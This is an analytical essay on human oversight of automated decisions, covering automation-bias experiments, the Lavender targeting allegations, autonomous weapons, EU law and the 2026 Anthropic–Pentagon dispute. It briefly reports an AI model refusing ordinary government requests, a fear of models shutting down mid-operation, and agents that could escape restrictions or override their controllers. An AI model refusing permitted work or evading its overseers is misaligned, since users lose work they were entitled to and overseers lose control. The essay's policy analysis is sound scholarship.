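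People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o available. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with correct advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

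Some of this gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice, which the comparison group received in all six cases, rather than automation bias. A third group with no advice would have separated that benefit from the harm of wrong advice. Even so, the training clearly didn't make the doctors immune to wrong advice.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included a comparison group without AI. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and some could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. The pattern persisted in later experiments that added time pressure, or that paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback. Solving puzzles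 is very different from reviewing air strikes, and participants weren't told to supervise the assistant. But a rule that gives reviewers more time and rewards them for accuracy may still leave much of the problem in place.

People who review a machine's work may also get worse at doing that work themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may explain the drop. If the cause was lost practice, the same could happen to officers and judges, as Saxon feared, and reviewers might lose the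 ability to correct the machine after several years of using it.

### Does adding a person help?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, a person and an AI together did better than a person alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, while the combination tended to gain when people were creating something, such as a piece of writing.

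Whether people and machines together did better than either alone depended heavily on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. The people overruled the machine too often when it was right. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 90%. These people knew enough about birds to recognise when the machine was wrong.

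These experiments predate today's models, so their scores are out of date. The pattern may still hold, and if it does, human review may add errors to more tasks than it did in 2023, because machines now outperform people at more of them. A court may make fewer errors if its unaided judges start consulting a program, but more if it adds a judge to a program that is already more accurate than the judge.

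Some extra errors may be acceptable if the purpose of the review is to give people a human decision. A reviewer who approves everything adds no errors, but he doesn't serve that purpose either, because he never changes the automated decision.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that many rules on human oversight make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict "solely automated" decisions, a phrase familiar from EU law. Others insist that officials must be free to override the algorithm, or that their involvement must be "meaningful". Green's argument runs roughly as follows:

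1. These policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. So the policies do not protect the public as they promise to.
4. But the promise makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and to blame the person in the loop when something goes wrong.

Step 2 is strongest for the kind of review that governments usually set up, in which an official sees a score and little else, but the bird experiment shows that people with real expertise can sometimes correct a machine. Step 4 is harder to test, because nobody knows which algorithms governments would have rejected if they hadn't been able to promise human oversight. But it explains why an empty review can be worse than none. If a program openly jails people by itself, the public can argue about whether it should, but that argument may never start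 if a judge signs each of the program's decisions.

Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify automating the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan. The burden belongs with the agency because it can test whether the oversight works, which the person overseeing the algorithm usually can't do.

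But institutions can neglect their duties too. The office that oversees the American military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that officials admitted some AI weapons projects did not closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

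### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known allegation that human review in war was only a formality comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and said it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and called their own role a "stamp of approval". The officers said the army had allowed such brief reviews after a sample check found the program about 90% accurate.

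The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions in international law and the military's own rules.

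Both accounts could be partly true. A rule can require independent verification while the people responsible for it spend 20 seconds on it. The anonymous officers may also have described a particular unit or period, not the usual practice. Records of when each file was opened and approved, and what the analyst looked at in between, would settle much of the disagreement, but outsiders do not have them.

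If the officers' account is right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets and carried out the attacks. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered it. But the officer who spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male would have failed the tracking condition. If the program was wrong about one person in ten, it marked about 3,700 people by mistake, and this check would have missed most of them, since they were presumably men too.

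### If review is quick it is empty, if it is thorough it is slow

People who doubt that human control can work often argue that a quick review of each decision is meaningless, while a thorough one wastes the machine's speed. They expect an army or court that automated to save time to soon press its reviewers to hurry. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised this worry at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

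The reported figures from Gaza suggest that the choice is sometimes less stark. Checking 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could finish the longer check in a month. Whether somebody belongs to an armed group rarely changes within a month, so checking this thoroughly would have required more staff and caused some delay, but would not have made the army lose the war. Where the person is and who is with them can change within minutes, so somebody would have to check that again just before the attack.

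The pace of a whole campaign is also weak evidence of how carefully people reviewed each target. NOTUS mentions reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation in Iran. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, but if 100 teams shared the work, each could have spent almost two and a half hours on each of its targets. With five teams, the time falls to about seven minutes. A rule on human control could set a minimum review time per target, or limit how many targets one officer may approve in a shift.

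Another reply is that reviewers needn't spend the same time on every case. Suppose a program decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. Reviewing every claim for half an hour would take 500 hours. If the program marks the 100 claims it is least sure of, and 40 of the 50 errors are among them, reviewing only those would take 50 hours and could catch most of the errors. The other ten errors would go unreviewed because the program was confident in those decisions. The agency could review a random sample of the remaining claims to find out what kind of people these errors affect. It could also have a second AI system monitor the first and alert a person, although methods for monitoring AI are still imperfect.

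Neither reply helps a warship under missile attack, because even one careful review would take too long. In that case, people can exercise control in advance, as Müller proposed, by limiting where the weapon may fire, for how long and at what. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a disagreement about whether control in advance is enough. Asaro insists that a person must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda, a writer on military law, thinks nobody needs to be involved then if commanders have properly followed a targeting procedure such as NATO's. In Roorda's view, those commanders would use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and would clearly be to blame if they used it anywhere else.

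Control in advance avoids the dilemma because the commander can take hours over a decision that the weapon carries out in seconds. But the facts may change after the launch, which is the weakness Human Rights Watch saw in Müller's proposal. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, since the commander approved an attack on a particular formation and not on any tank in the district.

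The commander's approval quickly goes out of date. If the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, after five minutes they could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of where the aircraft saw them, an area of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, they could be anywhere in about 314 square kilometres, an area sixteen times as large, with that many more villages she has not looked at. She could reasonably let the drones search the smaller area if her scouts had just checked it. To search the larger one, the drones should have to get her approval again or return to base.

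Control in advance doesn't prevent automation bias either, because it moves the important decision to an earlier point, where the commander may again be accepting a computer's recommendation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. They doubt that commanders will assess all this well just because a procedure requires it. But a commander who has staff and an afternoon to decide is much more likely to assess it well than an officer who has ten seconds to press a button.

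Courts can also set limits in advance, for example by letting a program release defendants accused of minor offences but never jail anyone. The judges who write such a rule control what the program does, but a defendant whose case they did not foresee still gets no hearing. The court therefore still needs a judge whom defendants can ask to review the decision.

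## Where to draw the line: criteria tested on cases

Hardly anyone wants an official to approve every parking fine, or wants a program to deport refugees with nobody checking. A legislature needs criteria to sort the decisions in between, and it can draw seven from the arguments about accuracy, responsibility, dignity and fair judgment.

### Seven criteria

The most obvious criterion is severity, or how much harm a wrong decision does. Severity matters to every argument about automation, but it doesn't by itself favour people over machines, because it is a reason to use whichever makes fewer mistakes. It mainly affects how much effort a decision deserves, including hearing the person affected and giving reasons.

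A decision is reversible if somebody can undo it. Reversibility matters especially when machines decide, because one program can repeat the same error thousands of times. A lender whose software wrongly refused everyone who had recently moved house could find those people and offer them loans, but an army can do nothing for people its drones have killed.

Being able to contest a decision is different from being able to reverse it. A defendant can appeal a wrongful conviction but can't get back the months in jail. A shop could easily reconsider a job applicant whom its software rejected, but the applicant may never learn that there was anything to contest. The claims to real reasons and a hearing support using contestability as a criterion. So does the argument about responsibility, since an appeal puts the decision before someone who has to answer for the result.

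Both the dignity objection and the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians support asking whether a decision targets a person. This criterion is more useful in war than elsewhere, because nearly every decision by a court or a bank is about a person.

Discretion is how much a rule leaves to the decision-maker's judgment. A speed limit leaves very little, so each case has a right answer, and a court can test a program against that answer. Such a test isn't possible for a sentencing range of 5 to 15 years, and mercy and a judge's reasons also matter most in decisions of this kind.

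Consent matters because people can usually waive their right to a hearing and to reasons for a decision, as two companies do when they agree to use a machine arbitrator.

The last criterion is the time available. When time is short, a person's approval is worth less but the machine is no better at the task, so people must either exercise control earlier or do without the machine.

### Stopping at full autonomy

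Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Hugging Face, would draw one line for every kind of AI agent. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they describe five levels of autonomy and argue that developers should stop below the highest. At the lowest level, the AI model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it picks a tool and its settings, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. The team reviewed how more autonomy affects values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety, and found that risks to people grow as users give up control.

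One reason is that errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and nobody notices its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task without error about two-thirds of the time, and a 50-step task just over a third of the time. Another is that an agent free to run any code could override the people meant to control it.

Growing risk doesn't show where to stop, though, because the benefits may be growing as well. Mitchell and colleagues accept this for some values. An agent that needs less guidance is more helpful, for example to a blind person finding their way on a busy staircase. To justify stopping at the fourth level, they would have to show that the fifth adds more risk than benefit, which depends on what the agent is for.

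Their scale also measures how much freedom the software has, which has little to do with what is at stake. A program that jails every defendant above some risk score is at the second level, because it only chooses between two paths. An agent that writes ten lines of code to draw a chart on an offline computer appears to be at the top level. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that they oppose only agents that run code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude this one, but then the constraints would matter more than the agent's ability to write code.

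In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion with a different definition. They call AI fully autonomous when it can develop its own objectives and no responsible person oversees it. By this definition, neither the chart-drawing agent nor a drone that an army has told to kill every armed man in a district is fully autonomous, because people set their objectives. Yet they write that a weapon that merely adapts to its surroundings, without responsible oversight, is enough to threaten humanity's existence. Their definition therefore leaves out a case they particularly fear, but their main demand in every case is responsible oversight.

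They also refuse to set a date after which full autonomy might become acceptable, because they think some of their arguments will always apply. One is that AI learns bias and deception from human examples, and no generation of people has been free of these faults. If so, the people overseeing the AI have them too. Oversight then helps only if people and machines tend to make different mistakes, so that one can catch the other's.

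Most of the risks in both papers, such as inaccuracy and misaligned goals, are about performance. These risks are good reasons not to let an agent choose its own goals or escape its restrictions as long as methods for keeping models within their instructions are imperfect, but they don't support a permanent ban.

### People and objects

*The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) combines several criteria by ranking the arguments behind them. Objections of principle come first, so if an autonomous weapon would violate a commander's duty or a victim's right, no good outcome can outweigh the violation. Where no such duty or right is at stake, the paper compares consequences, including the risk of arms races and war. It defends this ranking by pointing out that international law has a few fundamental rules that allow no exceptions for the sake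 of a greater good.

Their ranking gives different answers for three weapons that already exist:

- Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, may fire with nobody approving. It attacks rockets, and its operators have only a split second to object. Officers must choose the area it protects in accordance with the law.
- The Super aEgis II, a South Korean border gun, can identify and shoot intruders by itself, but a person should approve each attack. A sentry post usually has time for this.
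- Brimstone, a British missile that can search an area for armoured vehicles, needs an officer to assess the area and the time of the attack beforehand. The officer must also be able to call it off before it strikes.

So they would not allow any weapon that targets people to be fully autonomous. They would also restrict some machines that kill nobody, such as an unmanned underwater vehicle that could follow submarines carrying nuclear missiles. If a country could no longer hide its submarines, it might doubt its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would make a crisis more dangerous.

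The ranking is hardest to accept when following a principle means that more people die. Kahn's officer could send machines that would spare ten civilians, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would have to forbid it if the machines chose which soldiers to kill. The appeal to international law doesn't settle the matter, because sparing civilians is one of that law's most basic duties, and using a machine that spared more of them might fulfil it better. Someone would have to show that killing by machine breaks an equally basic rule, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

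The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a simpler line in 2021. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it would limit the targets, the duration and area of operation, and use near civilians, and it would require supervision that lets people intervene. These rules would allow the Phalanx, ban a mine that explodes only under soldiers, and allow the Harpy only with strict limits on its search.

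The argument about responsibility supports the ban on unpredictable weapons. The other ban, on weapons that target people, is harder to justify by dignity alone. It is odd to let a machine destroy a tank that may have four people inside but forbid it to shoot one soldier walking beside the tank.

The line between people and objects is partly a practical rule of thumb about which targets a machine can judge. A tank on a battlefield is usually a lawful target, and its crew can climb out if they want to surrender. A figure on foot may be a farmer, or a soldier too badly wounded to fight. The rule is fairly good, although it would fail for a tank in a playground. Better sensors would weaken this practical reason for the ban, leaving the dignity objection to support it.

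### When a score is the decision

In civil life, the line in European law depends on how much a human contributed to the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) mentions the refusal of a social benefit and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

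In January 1978, France barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for any decision that assessed human behaviour. The criterion was whether the decision required discretion, whereas the criteria in Article 22 of the GDPR are the severity of the decision's effects and the person's consent.

Under European regulators' guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to click "approve", because human involvement must be more than "a token review". The case is harder when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies scores to banks. A bank can say its staff made the decision, and the agency can say it only supplied a number. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

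Suppose 200 of a bank's 1,000 applicants score below some threshold. If staff refuse 196 of the 200, the decision is in effect automated, whereas if they refuse 110, they are evidently weighing something besides the score. The count isn't conclusive, since careful staff might refuse the same 196 people for their own reasons. The bank could test this by removing the score from some of the files it gives staff. The same test would help show whether a judge was obeying the rule in *Loomis*.

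Rijo reports that the same court ruled in February 2025 that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must take its claim to a regulator or court and can't just refuse to answer. John, the bank robber with 11 years to serve, would want this rule too, but his case would need a law about sentencing.

The largest test of Article 22 concerns Uber. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under European privacy law (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers when they flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and had removed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018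 to 2022. The authority's deputy chair said a person should have reviewed the decisions first (quoted in Xinhua, 2026, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

The criteria give different results for Uber's two reasons. Low ratings build up over weeks, so someone has time to read the complaints before a driver loses their income. Fraud may be more urgent, so it might be reasonable to let software suspend a driver for a day, but only if a person checks the case within that day.

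Governments disagree about whether to prohibit significant automated decisions by default or allow them and correct mistakes later. Since February 2026, Britain has permitted these decisions with safeguards, except where they use especially sensitive data such as health records. That approach suits a refused loan, which the lender can reconsider the next week, but not deportation, where a later correction may not undo the harm. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR doesn't always prevent such harm either, because a national law can authorise even a severe automated decision if the law includes suitable safeguards.

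In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package, the Digital Omnibus, on 21 October 2026. The main GDPR changes described in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* concern personal data and AI training, not Article 22. The present wording stands until Parliament and the governments agree on a text. Parliament will probably not settle its own position before February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

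### A list of uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. Its high-risk class includes many systems that mark exams, select job applicants, score borrowers, assess benefit or asylum claims, or help judges apply the law. Makers must test and document high-risk systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Other uses carry lighter duties or none, and the Act doesn't apply to military systems.

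The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers programs that only advise. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a program that recommends refusing an asylum claim may fall outside the rule if an official properly considers the recommendation. Under the AI Act, the program must meet accuracy standards, which helps the applicant even when the official is tired. But a list doesn't distinguish between harmless and terrible effects of the same use. A program that flags possible welfare fraud may lead to a phone call or stop a family's income.

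Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission had proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. KIberblick reports that the Act's postponed deadlines became law in July 2026, so companies probably have until late 2027 to comply. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the amendments also gave governments until August 2027 to set up regulatory "sandboxes" for AI and banned systems that make nude images of real people from December 2026.

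### Eight cases

The table applies the seven criteria to eight decisions, assuming that nobody reviews the machine's output before it takes effect.

| | Severity | Reversible? | Targets a person? | Discretion | Contestable afterwards? | Consent? | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Very high if it misses a missile or hits an airliner | No | No | Little in a cleared area | Only through an inquiry | No | Seconds |
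| Anti-personnel drone | Death | No | Yes | A lot | Not by the dead | No | Seconds to hours |
| Bail | Weeks or months in jail | Release is, lost time isn't | Yes | A lot | Yes, but from jail | No | Hours |
| Small claim | Usually money | Mostly | Yes, two parties | Some | Yes, before a judge | Possible if both agree | Weeks |
| Parking fine | Low | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | No | Weeks |
| Credit | Moderate | Mostly | Yes | The lender's own policy | Yes, if the applicant knows why | Often, under pressure | Minutes to days |
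| Welfare fraud flag | Low for a phone call, high if payments stop | Partly | Yes | Some | Yes, but rent is due meanwhile | No | Days or weeks |
| Asylum | Possibly death after deportation | Not reliably after deportation | Yes | A lot | Only if deportation waits | No | Months |

Parking fines are the easiest case to automate. A wrong fine costs little, the city can refund it, and the driver can appeal. The anti-personnel drone is at the other extreme, and no criterion clearly supports letting it fire without human approval. Small claims and credit decisions can be automated as long as people can get a human review that might change the result.

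A legislature could allow a program to grant asylum but not refuse it. If a country receives 1,000 claims and the program classifies 300 as clearly strong, it could grant those 300 without review and leave the other 700 to officials. Wrongly granting asylum has drawbacks, but it doesn't send anybody back to be tortured. Similarly, a program could continue a family's benefits but not stop them, and a drone's software could cancel a strike when it detects a child but not start one.

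Officials would know the program had not granted the 700 claims, and might count that against the applicants. To prevent this, the government could mix in some claims the program would have granted, without marking them. Officials who refused many of those would have to explain why.

Treating favourable and unfavourable answers differently works only when the favourable one does little harm to anyone else, so a program that releases defendants should handle only minor charges. In a small claim between a tenant and a landlord, neither answer is the safe one, because the landlord loses whatever the tenant gains.

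### When the criteria conflict

Adding up points for each criterion would give bad results, because being able to contest a decision counts for much less when nobody can reverse it. A right of appeal, for example, does little for an asylum seeker if the government deports her before anyone hears the appeal.

In missile defence, the severity of the consequences is a reason to involve a person, but there is no time to do so at the last moment. Whether such urgency justifies automation depends on its cause. An incoming missile leaves a ship's crew no choice. An asylum office with a two-year backlog is in a hurry because its government employed too few officials, and that doesn't justify refusing people asylum automatically. Armies fall in between, because each hurries partly to keep up with its enemy's faster machines.

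The criteria of discretion and severity can also conflict. A parliament might pass a law to deport anyone who overstays a visa by a day. The rule leaves nothing to decide, so a program could apply it perfectly, including to a woman who spent that day in hospital having a baby. Her case is a reason to give somebody discretion rather than automate the rule. If the absence of discretion were enough to justify automation, a government could justify automating any decision by writing a cruder law. A fixed rule is a good reason to automate only when people can accept its occasional unfairness, as they can with parking fines.

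Consent is weak when people badly need what is on offer. A man with an urgent repair bill will agree to whatever process the lender uses. He can give real consent only if a human decision is available at about the same price and speed. If it isn't, the lender should have to justify the automated decision on the other criteria.

### What too broad a limit would cost

Suppose a small country issues 200,000 parking fines a year and requires an official to spend half an hour reviewing each one. The reviews take 100,000 hours, enough to handle 5,000 asylum claims at 20 hours each. The country could hire more officials, but as long as their number is limited, protecting drivers from small mistakes means asylum seekers wait longer or get a more hurried hearing.

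A limit has a different drawback when it covers useful software. Agents now often complete long programming tasks, and a programmer who had to approve every piece of code before the agent ran it might face hundreds of requests a day. After the first few dozen, most programmers would start approving without reading, so the rule would not help them catch the one request that would delete the customer records. A narrower rule would let the agent run code freely on an isolated copy of the system and require approval before it changed anything that customers use. The programmer might then get three requests a day and have time to read them.

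## Who should set the limits: companies, governments and multi-stakeholder forums

Engineers can measure how often a bail program makes mistakes, and they know other things that whoever sets the limit needs to know, such as which kinds of case the program handles badly. But no measurement shows how many people it is worth jailing by mistake to prevent one violent crime, and an engineer has no more authority to answer that than a nurse or a bus driver. Somebody still has to decide how much the program's failures matter, and in 2026 a company and a government fought in public over which of them had the right to decide.

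### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had only the written terms to enforce the two prohibitions, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

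In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called its concerns "understandable" and gave it three days to comply. He threatened to do one of two contradictory things if it refused: designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

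Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the President's order, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

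The company gave a different kind of reason for each refusal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to help the Pentagon improve them. His objection to surveillance, by contrast, gets stronger as models improve. American law lets the government buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model can combine those records into a picture of anyone's life.

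DW, the German broadcaster, reports that a Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without people. If he meant it, Anthropic was refusing things the Pentagon did not plan to ask for. The dispute was mainly over who had the right to rule those things out.

### Who gets a veto?

The government's argument goes roughly like this:

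1. In a democracy, decisions about how to fight belong to people who answer to the voters.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. No voter chose the supplier.
4. So a supplier should not forbid lawful military uses.

Hegseth complained of "unelected tech executives". The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's position undemocratic and, according to Lawfare, said that no company may "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". The America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that it can't become embedded in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

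Amodei accepts step 1 but in effect denies step 2. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that operational decisions are the military's job and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He has a point, because a manufacturer that won't certify its ladder for 200 kilograms isn't telling the builder what to build. A refusal to sell becomes a veto only when the buyer has no other supplier, and Hegseth himself said that the Pentagon had many.

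AFPI's point is stronger during a war, when an army can't quickly replace its software. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. A supplier that introduced new restrictions at that moment would have a great deal of power over the army. But Anthropic's restrictions had been in its military terms from the start, and the Pentagon was the side that wanted to change them. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

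In a disputed account, Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Making officers wait for a company's decision is much closer to giving it a veto over operations than a contract clause is. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond the restrictions themselves, and the call Michael described was a way to relax them. Still, a flat prohibition would have been better for the chain of command, even though it forbids more, because officers can plan around it.

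Step 4 relies heavily on the word "lawful". The Pentagon's directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, so "any lawful use" could cover most of what Anthropic refused. Michael's appeal to what Congress has passed would be more persuasive if Congress had considered the question. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, complains that ad hoc haggling is setting the rules instead. Another Lawfare article calls the American approach "regulation by contract". Such contracts protect everyone else poorly because the two parties can rewrite them between themselves. The article mentions that, after a backlash, OpenAI announced on social media changes to key terms of its Pentagon deal.

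Most of us would not trust either a company or a defence secretary to set these limits alone, whoever is in charge. If the owner of a satellite company refused to let the army use its network to defend an ally he disliked, many people who sided with Anthropic would want the government to win. Many who sided with Hegseth would want a company to refuse if a future president wanted to use a model to track the opposition's donors under a law that nobody had updated. A company's refusal is useful when nobody else has set a limit, but it covers only that company's product, and a competitor may step in the same evening.

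### What the courts decided

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. One fear in the memorandum was that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war, but the company had no access to the model once the military was running it, and by August the government had largely abandoned that claim. Michael had written on 2 March that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat. Two days later he emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" about a new contract.

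In a second case, about a parallel designation under a different law, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, who took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

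Katsas's worry has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to resolve the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May another judge in the majority, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box". In Lin's court, government lawyers argued that models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware. That argument also supports Amodei's reason for refusing, because if the Pentagon can't test a model well enough to rule out an unexpected shutdown, it can't rule out an unexpected attack either.

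On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

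Neither court settled who should set limits on autonomous weapons. Lin protected a company's right to criticise the government, and said the Pentagon may buy its AI from any supplier it chooses. The appeals court held that current law, which Congress could change, makes the Secretary responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.

Some members of Congress want to set the limits themselves. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Approval of a particular use would then be on the record,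 and voters could remove the members who approved it.

### The case for a wider forum

A multi-stakeholder forum is a body, permanent or one-off, in which governments, companies, experts, campaigners or citizens deliberate together on a rule. Some forums bring together organisations with an interest in the outcome. Others, such as citizens' juries, bring together ordinary people chosen partly by lot. People who favour such forums usually argue as follows:

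1. People whom a rule affects should have a say in it.
2. No single group knows enough to write a good rule.
3. A rule works better when the people who live under it accept it.
4. So a body that brings these people together should help to write the rule.

Step 1 supports forums most strongly where elections fail to protect the people affected. A family living under a foreign army's drones has no vote in the country that sends the drones. Defendants awaiting trial are few and unpopular, and politicians rarely lose an election over them. A forum could give these people a seat, although it has to make a deliberate effort to include them.

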